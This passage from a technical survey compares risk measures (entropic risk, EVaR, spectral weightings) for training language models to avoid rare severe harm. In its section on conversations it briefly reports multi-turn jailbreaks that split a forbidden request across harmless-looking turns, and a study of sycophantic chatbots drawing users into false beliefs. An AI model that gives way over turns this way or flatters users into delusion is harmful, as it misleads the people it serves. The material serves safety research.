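| 500 | 148 | about $10^{64}$ |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | more than $10^{9{,}000}$ |

Entropic risk treats mild harm almost as the average does but nearly eliminates severe harm. Its penalty increases gradually with severity, whereas CVaR's starts abruptly at the threshold.

The constant $M$ depends on the new policy, so the formula is an equation to solve, as it was for CVaR. While disasters remain, $M$ is large and training applies less pressure against milder harm. Under policy A, $M$ is 23, and the pressure against a reply with a loss of 100 is about a thirteenth of what it would be when training on the average loss. Once the disasters are nearly gone, $M$ falls toward 1 and the pressure against milder harm recovers.

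The equation can have several solutions. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* points out that the entropic formula is concave in the policy's probabilities. A stationary policy is therefore guaranteed to be the best one when a developer maximizes the formula to seek rare high rewards, but not when a developer minimizes it to avoid harm.

Entropic risk avoids CVaR's flat region because its gradient never vanishes, and the gradient grows as harm becomes rarer. If the loss is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and $\theta = 10$, the rate at which risk falls as the harm rate falls is about 0.3 when 30% of replies are harmful, 2 when 5% are, and 96 when 0.1% are. Training on the average loss would give a rate of 1 throughout.

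### Why exponentials make training unstable

When one reply is a complete episode, a program can calculate the weights $e^{\theta X}/M$ without overflow by subtracting the largest loss in the batch from every loss before taking exponentials. Overflow is harder to avoid when an episode has many steps. Reinforcement learning then usually trains a *critic*, a second network that predicts the total still to come, and for entropic risk the critic often has to predict an exponential. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic overflows just above $e^{88}$, so a loss of 1,000 at $\theta = 0.1$, which gives $e^{100}$, is too large.

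Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, demonstrated the problem on CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a cart. They work with rewards, so a negative parameter means risk aversion. At −1 and −0.1, the critic's values and gradients shrank almost to zero. At 0.1 and 1, they were orders of magnitude larger than those of a standard method. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. Harm scores are positive losses, so with them risk aversion makes the exponentials explode instead of shrink. Even in a 10-by-10 grid world with a penalty of −10 for falling off a cliff, an agent trained with a parameter of −10 never learned to reach its destination.

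Granados and Pacheco's fix has three parts. The critic predicts the logarithm of the exponential value, so its output stays moderate. The update then subtracts a common constant from the exponents in each batch, which rescales the gradient without changing its direction, and clips any values that are still extreme. With this fix, all four settings on CartPole produced optimal policies. In three simulated robot tasks, where one region added zero-mean random noise to the reward, the agent learned to avoid that region and outperformed an earlier exponential method. They warn that the fix may still not be enough in every setting.

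*Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant et al., 2025) changes the objective that the critic minimizes. Let $V$ be the critic's predicted risk, and let the target $T$ be the loss at this step plus the predicted risk from the next step on. The usual objective is the squared difference between $e^{\theta V}$ and $e^{\theta T}$. For small errors, this is close to the ordinary squared error multiplied by $e^{2\theta V}$. At $\theta = 0.1$, an error in a state whose $V$ is 100 higher than another's would count about 500 million times as much, even though adding 100 to every loss should make no difference to learning.

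Their alternative, which Murray and colleagues had introduced for financial hedging in 2022, depends only on the error $\delta = T - V$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\theta^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta\delta} - \theta\delta - 1\big].$$

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $V$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta(T-V)}] = 1$, so $V = \frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta T}]$. The critic that minimizes this loss predicts the entropic risk exactly.

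In a stock option hedging test with risk aversion set to 10, all five runs with squared exponentials failed, while all five with the Itakura–Saito loss converged. A third objective also converged, but its results varied more at high risk aversion, and it is correct only when returns follow a normal distribution. The squared exponentials also destabilized training in a simulated warehouse, at a much lower risk aversion of 0.1.

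The new loss still contains $e^{\theta\delta}$, so it can explode when an outcome is much worse than the critic predicted, as a disaster under policy A would be. Udovichenko and colleagues clipped the gradients in their hedging tests, as many implementations do. Clipping keeps training stable, but it also limits how strongly a rare disaster can influence the policy, and the exponential was used to increase that influence.

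### What the experiments have tested

Few of these experiments involve harmful text. Jonnalagadda and colleagues' tasks include walking along a cliff edge, controlling a diabetic patient's blood sugar in simulation, choosing a stock portfolio and controlling simulated robots. In their method, a negative parameter value targets the lowest returns, which correspond to the largest losses, and a positive value targets the highest.

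In the portfolio results for 2021 to 2023, every risk-averse setting had a total return between 22% and 46%, while the risk-neutral and risk-seeking settings lost between 50% and 90%. But a CVaR method that learned the whole distribution of returns did better than the risk-averse setting the researchers had selected on 2020 data. It returned 47%, compared with 22%, and its maximum drawdown was 19.1%, compared with 23.1%.

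There is also reason to doubt that exponential weighting produced the differences. To avoid calculating exponentials, the method trains its critic on a simplified target. According to the paper's analysis, when the critic has an accurate model of what happens next, this target reduces to the ordinary reward plus a term for how unpredictable the next state is. Converting back to units of reward means dividing by the risk parameter, so when that parameter is negative, the term becomes a bonus for unpredictability, which a risk-averse agent should not receive. On the cliff, only the agent's choices are random, so this bonus might explain why the risk-averse agent's paths were longer and more variable.

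Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the exponential objective to language models with the opposite aim. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, they used the risk-seeking sign to reward rare correct solutions to mathematics problems. Their method replaces GRPO's usual score for each reply with one based on $e^{\beta r}$ divided by its average over the group, where $\beta$ is their risk parameter. Compared with GRPO, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct rose by about 4 percentage points on average, and accuracy on a single attempt held steady or improved.

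Reversing the sign would give a risk-averse method with very little new code, but weighting each reply relative to its group would again obscure severity. In a group of eight replies, no reply can have more than eight times the average weight. If one reply has a loss of 1,000 and the others have none, its weight at $\theta = 0.01$ is already 7.997 times the average, so a loss of 10,000 would have almost the same effect.

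Dong and colleagues ran the most direct test of harm itself described so far. Their entropic method clearly improved on GRPO, but most of the hazardous episodes still ended badly.

Zhang and colleagues tested both entropic risk and CVaR on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, using models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Their method trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. At each token, it applies the risk measure to the log ratio between the reference model's probabilities and the trained model's, so "risk" here means drift from the reference model. Both measures reduced drift and usually improved the model's ability to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, but neither result shows whether severe outputs became rarer.

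### RVPO and the soft minimum across rewards

A similar formula appears in a method with a different purpose. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models on several reward signals at once, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Averaging them lets a high score on one signal make up for a failure on another. RVPO instead combines the $m$ standardized scores $Z_j$ of a single reply into

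$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m e^{-kZ_j}\Big),$$

which moves from the mean to the minimum as $k$ grows. The average inside the logarithm runs over the reward signals for one reply, whereas entropic risk averages over the outcomes that might occur. A reply that fails badly on every signal has no unevenness to penalize, so RVPO gives it the same score as a plain average would. A policy that gives such a reply once in a thousand conversations would therefore face no extra penalty.

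RVPO addresses the problem it was designed for. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that graders score against detailed criteria, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with RVPO scored 0.254, compared with 0.242 for GRPO with a single overall score and 0.207 for the method that averages standardized rewards. The soft minimum also puts more weight on a reward signal that is low because its judge is unreliable, though less than a strict minimum would.

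### Entropic value-at-risk

Ahmadi-Javid introduced a coherent relative of entropic risk in 2012. *Entropic value-at-risk* (EVaR) takes a tail fraction $\alpha$ in place of $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{\theta > 0}\Big\{\rho_\theta(X) + \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\theta}\Big\}.$$

Because the formula searches over every $\theta$, the scale problem disappears. If every loss doubles, the best $\theta$ halves and EVaR exactly doubles. *EVaR-Optimal Arm Identification in Bandits* (2025) explains the difference through the adversary. Entropic risk charges a price for each unit of KL divergence, while EVaR gives the adversary a fixed budget:

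$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\,\le\,\log(1/\alpha)} \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) places EVaR between CVaR and the worst case and describes it as the tightest upper bound on CVaR that exponential averages can give. The bound can still be very loose for rare disasters:

| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Policy A, CVaR | Policy A, EVaR | Policy B, both |
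|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 324 | 5 |
| 1% | 100 | 748 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |

At $\alpha = 20\%$, the two policies have the same CVaR, but policy A has a much higher EVaR. Under CVaR at this level, the adversary can make any single outcome at most five times as likely. EVaR limits only the total divergence, so the adversary can concentrate it on one rare disaster and make that disaster 324 times as likely. With EVaR, a developer who chooses a large $\alpha$ to get a stable estimate would still penalize policy A heavily.

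Chaudhary and colleagues suggest exploring EVaR for language model safety, but it would not remove CVaR's flat region for yes-or-no scores. In that region CVaR already equals the worst case, and EVaR lies between CVaR and the worst case, so it is flat too. Entropic risk with a fixed $\theta$ still has a gradient there. It also allows exact planning one step at a time, which Marthe and colleagues identify as its main computational advantage.

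## Spectral and distortion measures: choosing a weight for every quantile

CVaR weights losses equally within the tail, and entropic risk weights them by size. With a *spectral measure*, the developer chooses a weight for each quantile:

$$\rho_w(X) = \int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the $q$-quantile of the loss. The weights $w(q)$ must be nonnegative, integrate to one, and never fall as $q$ rises. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent if and only if its weights meet these three conditions.

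Subadditivity depends on the third condition. Suppose two rare situations each have a 1% chance of occurring. Harm $X$ causes a loss of 2 in the second situation only, and harm $Y$ causes a loss of 1 in the first only. Ranked separately, each harm's loss falls entirely within its own worst 1%, for a total of 3 across the two slices. In the sum $X+Y$, the worst 1% holds a loss of 2, and the remaining loss of 1 moves to the next 1%. If that milder slice had the larger weight, the risk of $X+Y$ would exceed the risks of $X$ and $Y$ added together.

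A *distortion measure* changes the probabilities instead. For losses that are never negative,

$$\rho_g(X) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(X>t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $g$ never decreases, $g(0)=0$ and $g(1)=1$. If a loss of $L$ has probability $p$ and the loss is otherwise zero, then $P(X>t)=p$ for every $t$ below $L$, so the measure equals $L\,g(p)$.

The two definitions are closely related. A quantile $Q(q)$ is the length of the range of $t$ for which $P(X \le t) < q$. Substituting this into the spectral formula and changing the order of integration gives

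$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,Q(q)\,dq = \int_0^\infty \left[\int_{P(X\le t)}^1 w(q)\,dq\right]dt, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(s) = \int_{1-s}^1 w(q)\,dq.$$

So $g(s)$ is the total weight on the worst fraction $s$ of outcomes. Pichler (2024), in *Higher order measures of risk and stochastic dominance*, derives a more general version using integration by parts. Since $w(q) = g'(1-q)$, the weights never decrease toward the worst outcomes if and only if the slope of $g$ never increases. A distortion measure with a continuous $g$ is therefore spectral exactly when $g$ is concave. Bäuerle and Glauner state the same condition as convexity of $1-g(1-s)$. Continuity rules out a jump at $s=0$, which would put weight on the single worst outcome, as the worst-case measure does.

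For the average, $w(q)=1$ and $g(s)=s$. For CVaR, $w(q)$ is $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and zero elsewhere, so $g(s)=\min(s/\alpha,1)$. For value-at-risk, $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $s=\alpha$. This $g$ is not concave, so value-at-risk is a distortion measure but not a spectral one.

### Four ways to choose the weights

| Weighting | $w(q)$ | $g(s)$ | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
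| Linear | $2q$ | $2s-s^2$ | 2 |
| Power | $(1+\lambda)q^\lambda$ | $1-(1-s)^{1+\lambda}$ | $1+\lambda$ |
| Exponential | $\lambda e^{\lambda q}/(e^\lambda-1)$ | $(1-e^{-\lambda s})/(1-e^{-\lambda})$ | $\lambda/(1-e^{-\lambda})$ |
| Wang | $\exp(\lambda\Phi^{-1}(q)-\lambda^2/2)$ | $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(s)+\lambda)$ | unlimited |

Here $\lambda > 0$ sets the degree of risk aversion and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

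Power weights are the easiest to interpret. When $\lambda$ is a whole number, $g(s)$ is the chance that at least one of $1+\lambda$ independent conversations exceeds a loss level that a single conversation exceeds with probability $s$. The measure is therefore the expected worst loss in $1+\lambda$ conversations. Linear weights give the expected worst loss in two conversations. The exponent in the exponential weights contains the rank $q$, whereas the exponent in entropic risk contains the loss, so the two measures differ despite their similar names.

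The Wang weighting comes from insurance pricing. Wang (1999), in *A Class of Distortion Operators For Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*, showed that it turns a normal loss with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ into another normal loss with mean $m+\lambda\sigma$. The table uses the form for losses in Wang's (2002) *A Universal Framework for Pricing Financial and Insurance Risks*.

Acerbi found no financial argument for preferring one set of weights and thought the choice expressed an investor's attitude to risk. Dowd and Cotter (2011), in *Spectral Risk Measures and the Choice of Risk Aversion Function*, tried to derive the weights from standard utility functions. An exponential utility function gave the exponential weights above. A power utility function gave $w(q) = c(1-q)^{c-1}$, where $c$ was supposed to measure risk aversion. But for normally distributed losses, the measured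 risk fell as $c$ rose, from 1.93 at $c=0.1$ to 0.10 at $c=0.9$, which Dowd and Cotter called perverse.

The distortion form of these weights, $g(s)=s^c$, explains the result. At $c=1$ it gives the plain average, and risk aversion increases as $c$ falls. The published figure for $c=0.1$ is also too low, since an exact calculation gives about 3.2. At that setting, a fifth of the total weight lies on the worst ten-millionth of outcomes, which is about the size of one slice in Dowd and Cotter's numerical method. When weights are unbounded, much of the measured risk can come from outcomes too rare to appear in any test.

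### How much each measure magnifies rare events

A loss of $L$ with probability $p$ contributes $Lp$ to the average and $L\,g(p)$ to a distortion measure, so the measure multiplies its contribution by a factor of $g(p)/p$. Policies A and B both have an average loss of 1, so their scores equal these factors. The last column of the table adds a loss of a million with a probability of one in a million, which also averages 1.

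| Measure | Policy B ($p=0.2$) | Policy A ($p=0.001$) | One in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=10\%$ | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear | 1.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Power, $\lambda=9$ | 4.46 | 9.96 | 10.0 |
| Exponential, $\lambda=10$ | 4.32 | 9.95 | 10.0 |
| Wang, $\lambda=1$ | 2.81 | 18.3 | 87 |

CVaR magnifies rare events by at most $1/\alpha$ and power weights by at most $1+\lambda$, but the Wang factor keeps rising as events get rarer. The Wang measure also separates the two policies more clearly. A's score is 6.5 times B's under it, compared with about twice B's under the CVaR, power and exponential measures in the table.

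When a model is already fairly safe, these limits make the whole measure close to a constant times the average loss. This is because $g(s)$ is close to its slope at zero times $s$ when losses above zero are rare. For example, a loss of 1 with probability 0.001 and a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a million both average 0.001, and power weights with $\lambda=9$ score both at about 0.01. The Wang measure scores the first at 0.018 and the second at 0.087. A developer who uses bounded weights to distinguish rare disasters from more frequent mild harm therefore needs a limit high enough for how rare the disasters are, and a limit of 10 is of little use for harms that occur once in a million conversations.

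Writing power weights as a blend of CVaRs leads to the same conclusion. With $\lambda=9$, CVaRs with a tail fraction below 1% make up only 0.4% of the blend.

As with entropic risk, stronger magnification means accepting more everyday harm. A developer who uses the Wang measure with $\lambda=1$ would prefer a loss of 18 in every conversation to policy A.

### Weighting by rank or by size

Under all of these measures, the weight on a loss depends on its rank. If the disasters under policy A had a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, every spectral score would double, while entropic risk with $\theta=0.01$ would rise from 314 to 1,309. Spectral measures are therefore much less sensitive than entropic risk to the scale of the harm scores and to errors in the most extreme ones.

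But a rank-based measure also magnifies trivial harms. If a model's worst reply has a loss of 10 and occurs once in a thousand conversations, the Wang measure still magnifies that loss 18-fold, while entropic risk with $\theta=0.01$ magnifies it by only about 5%.

Applying a spectral measure to $e^{\theta X}$ and converting back with $\frac{1}{\theta}\log$ combines the two approaches. Bäuerle and Glauner trace this *distortion-exponential* measure to Tsanakas and Desli (2003). With power weights at $\lambda=9$ and $\theta=0.001$, policy A scores 17, compared with 9.96 for the power weights alone and 1.72 for entropic risk alone. The measure is convex but not coherent, so the units of the harm score matter again.

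### The best policy under a KL penalty

The general formula for the best policy under a KL penalty requires $D(y)$, the rate at which risk rises as reply $y$ becomes more likely. Making $y$ slightly more likely raises $P(X>t)$ for every $t$ below its loss $\ell(y)$, so

$$D(y) = \int_0^{\ell(y)} w\big(P(X\le t)\big)\,dt.$$

As the loss $\ell(y)$ increases, $D(y)$ grows at a rate equal to the weight at that loss's rank. Equal weights give $D(y)=\ell(y)$, and the CVaR weights give $D(y)=(\ell(y)-v)_+/\alpha$, as before. The ranks come from the loss distribution under the policy being trained, so $D$ again depends on the policy.

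Power, exponential and Wang weights avoid CVaR's flat region. For a yes-or-no harm score, $D$ for the harmful reply is simply the slope of $g$ at the harm rate:

| Harm rate | CVaR, $\alpha=10\%$ | Power, $\lambda=9$ | Wang, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.40 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 10 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.9 | 13.3 |

Training on the average loss would give 1 in every row. Once harm is rare, CVaR and power weights act like average-loss training with the KL coefficient divided by ten.

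Wang weights behave differently because $D$ has no upper limit. With policy A as the reference, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=100$, the best policy gives the disaster a probability of exactly zero, because the weight on the disaster grows faster than the opposing pull of the KL penalty as the disaster becomes rarer. A language model's token probabilities can approach zero but never reach it, and the disaster stops appearing in training samples long before its probability gets that low.

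### Spectral constraints in reinforcement learning

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used these weightings as constraints for simulated robots before anyone tried them on language models. It replaced the weight function with a step function of $M$ steps, which makes the risk measure a weighted average of CVaRs, each with its own threshold. Once the thresholds are fixed, the constraint involves only the average of a convex function of the cost. An inner procedure looks for the best policy for given thresholds. An outer procedure keeps a probability distribution over thresholds and shifts it toward those whose policies earn high rewards while satisfying the constraints.

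Kim and colleagues proved that this method reaches a global optimum when the numbers of states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite, whereas earlier methods guaranteed only a local one. Their bound on the error from the staircase is proportional to the largest weight divided by $M$, so it guarantees nothing for Wang weights.

In one task, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers compared policies trained with CVaR, power and Wang constraints, using settings that gave similar average costs. Over 500 episodes, the CVaR policy had the widest gap between its median cost and its 99th percentile. One would expect this, because CVaR does not put extra weight on the worst part of the tail.

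### Seven weightings on one language model

Chittepu and colleagues made a similar comparison on the language model Qwen2.5-3B. Their experiment is the main evidence on how weightings other than CVaR's affect a language model, because other work on risk-averse fine-tuning, including the method Liu and colleagues published six months later, has mostly used CVaR alone.

Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), relaxes the dominance requirement to a target for weighted improvement over the reference policy, counting only the quantiles that improved:

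$$G_w = \int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $Q_\pi$ are the cost quantiles of the reference policy and the trained policy.

To calculate a gradient, Chittepu and colleagues treat the unweighted version of this sum as an *optimal transport* problem, in which two sets of points are matched to minimize a total penalty. Matching a trained-policy cost $x$ to a reference cost $y$ adds a penalty of $y-x$ if $y$ is larger and zero otherwise. Pairing the two lists in sorted order gives the smallest total, which equals the sum of the improvements. A small entropy term spreads each match over several partners, so the total changes smoothly as the costs change. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds this smoothed matching by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table.

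The next step is to work out how a change in the policy moves each quantile. If $F(t)=P(X\le t)$ and $f$ is the density of costs, the exact relation is

$$\nabla Q_\pi(q) = -\,\frac{\nabla F(t)}{f(t)} \quad\text{at } t = Q_\pi(q).$$

The density is unknown, so Chittepu and colleagues leave it out. Ignoring the smoothing, each reply's bonus is then the total weight of the improved quantiles at or above its cost. A multiplier scales these bonuses, and it rises when the policy misses the target and falls when the policy exceeds it.

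Leaving out the density makes the update less sensitive to severe harm. The exact $D(y)$ grows with the loss, but the bonus depends only on which quantiles lie above that loss. The worst reply in a batch receives almost no bonus whether its loss is 10 or 1,000. Losses are sparse in the tail, so the density $f$ is small there, and dividing by it would have strengthened the update for severe outputs. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (2025) describes an alternative that sums gradients of $F$, weighted by the slope of $g$. The density then cancels, but $g$ has to be smooth.

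For the experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgments of helpfulness and harm. They used $\alpha=10\%$ for CVaR and value-at-risk, $\lambda=2$ for power weights, $\lambda=3$ for exponential weights and $\lambda=0.7$ for Wang weights. They smoothed the value-at-risk weight into a bell curve around the 0.9-quantile. With these settings, CVaR could increase the weight on rare events at most tenfold, and the linear, power and exponential weights could increase it at most about threefold.

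The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs. The cost differences are on the paper's scale, where Safe RLHF's average cost was 139 lower than the starting model's.

| Weighting | Share of safe replies | Average cost minus Safe RLHF's | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0.97 ± 0.00 | +12.5 ± 2.8 | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| Wang | 0.96 ± 0.00 | −5.7 ± 5.0 | 24.7% / 25.5% |
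| Power | 0.96 ± 0.01 | +3.5 ± 6.3 | 30.4% / 20.7% |
| Exponential | 0.96 ± 0.01 | −8.2 ± 11.0 | 28.0% / 19.9% |
| Linear | 0.94 ± 0.03 | +7.3 ± 7.6 | 34.2% / 28.9% |
| Uniform | 0.92 ± 0.05 | −7.9 ± 11.2 | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| Value-at-risk | 0.88 ± 0.10 | +66.1 ± 46.7 | 39.6% / 31.8% |

The share of safe replies was 0.93 for Safe RLHF and 0.55 for the starting model. The cost model that guided training also scored the replies for safety, which may inflate the results for all the trained models.

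CVaR had the highest share of safe replies but a worse average cost than Safe RLHF. Its weighted cost, which counts only the worst tenth, was better than Safe RLHF's by 56.6 ± 10.4. CVaR is meant to accept a worse average for a better tail, so this result is the experiment's best evidence that the choice of weights had its intended effect.

The comparison between weightings is less certain. Safe RLHF used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the uniform version of RAD is the better baseline. The five-point gap between CVaR and uniform weights is no larger than the standard deviation of the uniform runs.

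On HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests that did not appear in training, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two replies was less harmful. Power weights had the clearest advantage, with standard deviations of under three percentage points for wins and losses. The value-at-risk model won more often than it lost, even though it had the lowest share of safe replies on BeaverTails. However, its win and loss rates varied by about ten points between runs. Neither test measures how severe the remaining unsafe replies were.

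### Gains that can hide a worse tail

Let $G_w^-$ be the weighted sum of the quantile gaps where the trained policy is worse than the reference. Chittepu and colleagues show that

$$\rho_w(X_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \rho_w(X_\pi) = G_w - G_w^-.$$

A policy that lowers the spectral measure by $\kappa$ therefore always meets the target $G_w\ge\kappa$, but a policy can also meet the target while the measure rises. Suppose the reference policy always has a cost of 0, and the trained policy has a cost of −20 in 99% of replies and 5,000 in the other 1%. With uniform weights, $G_w$ is 19.8, well above the target of 10 used in the experiment, even though the average cost has risen from 0 to 30.2. This policy would violate the constraint in Safe RLHF, which required an average cost of at most −10. The uniform version of RAD is thus looser than that constraint, although it was meant to strengthen it.

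Training may also fail to improve quantiles that are already worse than the reference. A small improvement at such a quantile leaves $G_w$ unchanged, so before smoothing, the update contains no term that would improve it. Chittepu and colleagues say that $G_w^-$ typically approaches zero near the end of training, but they report only the difference $G_w-G_w^-$. Constraining $\rho_w(X_\pi)$ directly would avoid the problem.

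### The Wang weight in the experiment

The results for Wang weights have a separate problem. Chittepu and colleagues print the weight as

$$\frac{\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\lambda)}{1-\Phi(\lambda)}.$$

The numerator is a distortion function, but the weight should be the derivative of a distortion function. At $\lambda=0.7$, the printed weights integrate to about 2.85 instead of 1. The largest is only 1.45 times their average, so they emphasize the tail less than linear weights do. The standard Wang weights with the same $\lambda$ would multiply the weight on policy A's disasters by 8.4 and the weight on a one-in-a-million event by 25.

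The published results suggest that the experiment used the formula as printed. The Wang model's improvement over the starting model was 432.69 weighted and 144.63 unweighted, a ratio of 2.99. For the power and exponential weights, the ratio was close to 1. The row labeled "Wang" therefore probably describes a model trained with nearly equal weights. That model still had about the same share of safe replies as the power and exponential models, so strong emphasis on the tail may not be what raised their shares.

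## Why a risk judgment can reverse during a conversation

In most of the comparisons so far, an episode was one prompt and one reply. A real conversation has many turns, so a developer has to decide whether the loss $X$ covers a single reply or the whole exchange. If it covers the whole exchange, then under most risk measures the plan with the lowest risk at the start can have the highest risk halfway through, even though nothing unforeseen has happened.

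### Harm that builds up over turns

Recent work suggests that scoring each reply separately misses a lot of harm. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open-weight models against a persistent hostile user, played by a second copy of the same model. A safety classifier rated 85–100% of the first replies as safe, 38–61% of the sixth, and 15–44% of the 51st. It rated more of the user's messages as safe later in the conversation, so the latest message alone probably doesn't explain the decline. Earlier concessions stay in the text that the model reads and may make further ones more likely. However, the study used only two harmful requests, and a mild-looking message can still serve a harmful aim.

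*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compares asking for a harmful result in one message with working toward it over several messages. On 132 malicious scenarios, the harm score rose from 0% to 14.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 9.9% to 86.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Replies can also be harmful in combination. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define a class of sessions that violate a policy although every turn scores below the threshold for concern. For example, a user might split a forbidden procedure into innocent-looking questions and then assemble the answers. Adding up each reply's loss would miss this harm, so the developer needs a judge that reads the whole transcript. Such judges vary widely in accuracy. On conversations with human-written attacks, Qwen3Guard ranked a harmful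 session above a harmless one 99.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for Llama Guard 3.

Other harms come from feedback between the user and the model. *DelusionEval* (2026) builds its tests from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals while using chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates 100-round conversations between a flattering chatbot and a user who reasons correctly but doesn't suspect flattery. In some conversations the user quickly settled on the truth, and in others on a false belief, although the chatbot followed the same policy in all of them.

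Risk doesn't always rise as a conversation goes on. In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) challenged nine models' correct answers up to eight times. A wrong answer was more likely after an abrupt change from one message to the next, but less likely after a larger total of changes. Selection may account for part of this, since the data at each point included only conversations in which the model had kept answering correctly through the earlier changes.

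### A plan to help that turns into a refusal

Suppose one user in ten turns hostile during a conversation. The model can then refuse, which has a loss of 2, or help, which has a loss of 10 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise. Conversations with the other users have no loss. The developer measures risk by CVaR at $\alpha = 10\%$.

At the start, a plan to refuse hostile users has a loss of 2 in 10% of conversations, so its CVaR over the worst 10% is 2. A plan to help them has a loss of 10 in 1% of conversations. Those conversations make up a tenth of the worst 10%, so the CVaR is 1, and helping looks better. Once a user has turned hostile, refusing always has a loss of 2, while helping has a loss of 10 in the worst tenth of cases. The CVaR is now 2 for refusing and 10 for helping, so refusing looks better.

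| Measure | When | Refuse | Help | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, $\alpha = 10\%$ | At the start | 2 | 1 | Help |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 10\%$ | After the hostile turn | 2 | 10 | Refuse |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.2$ | At the start | 0.24 | 0.31 | Refuse |
| Entropic risk, $\theta = 0.2$ | After the hostile turn | 2 | 2.47 | Refuse |

The CVaR judgment reverses because the worst 10% covers different outcomes before and after the hostile turn. At the start, the hostile conversations make up exactly the worst 10%, so CVaR averages over all of them, and helping has the lower average loss. After the hostile turn, the worst 10% of outcomes are those that were the worst 1% at the start. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives the general rule that the CVaR at the start is a combination of later CVaRs at changed tail fractions. In this example, the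 fraction for hostile conversations changes from 10% to 100%, which gives the plain average. A developer who recalculates at 10% therefore applies a stricter standard than the one that selected the plan.

### What time consistency requires

Let $R_t(X)$ be the risk of the conversation's total loss, given what the model knows after turn $t$. The measure is *time-consistent* if

$$R_t(X) = R_t\big(R_{t+1}(X)\big).$$

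This means we can replace the rest of the conversation with its risk at the next turn without changing today's risk. Under the plan to help, $R_1(X)$ is 10 if the user turns hostile and 0 otherwise. The CVaR of $R_1(X)$ is 10, but $R_0(X)$ is 1, so CVaR fails the test.

Beiglböck and colleagues show that the equation is equivalent to the rule that if one loss is no riskier than another in every situation that could hold at the next turn, it is no riskier now. The equation implies the rule because $R_t$ is monotone. Conversely, $R_{t+1}(X)$ is a fixed amount by turn $t+1$, so its risk then is that amount. $X$ and $R_{t+1}(X)$ therefore have equal risk in every situation at turn $t+1$, and by the rule they have equal risk at turn $t$.

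Entropic risk passes because it is computed from an average. By definition, $e^{\theta R_1(X)}$ is the average of $e^{\theta X}$ given the first turn. Averaging again over the possible first turns gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$, so $R_0(R_1(X)) = R_0(X)$. This argument works only if $\theta$ stays the same throughout. With $\theta = 0.1$ at the start and 0.2 after the hostile turn, helping would have a lower risk than refusing at the start (0.17 against 0.22) but a higher risk after the hostile turn.

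Acciaio and Penner survey weaker forms of consistency. CVaR violates even one of the weakest, which requires that if a loss will be acceptable tomorrow in every situation, it is acceptable today. Suppose half of all conversations have a certain loss of 10, and the other half have a loss of 20 with probability 5% and no loss otherwise. At the start, the CVaR at the 10% level is 12.5. Once the kind of conversation is known, it is 10 in either case. If the limit $\tau$ is 10, the policy exceeds it at the start but meets it once the kind of conversation is known.

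### Why only entropic risk survives

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that entropic risk is essentially the only option. They assume that each $R_t$ is monotone, gives a zero loss zero risk, and is translation-invariant for any amount that is certain by turn $t$. They also assume that every turn brings fresh, continuous randomness. The theorem then has three conditions:

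- Terminal-law invariance: the risk at the start depends only on the probability distribution of the final loss.
- Relevance: a loss of any fixed positive size has a positive risk at the start if it occurs with any positive probability, however small.
- Time consistency, as defined above.

A measure that meets all three must have the form

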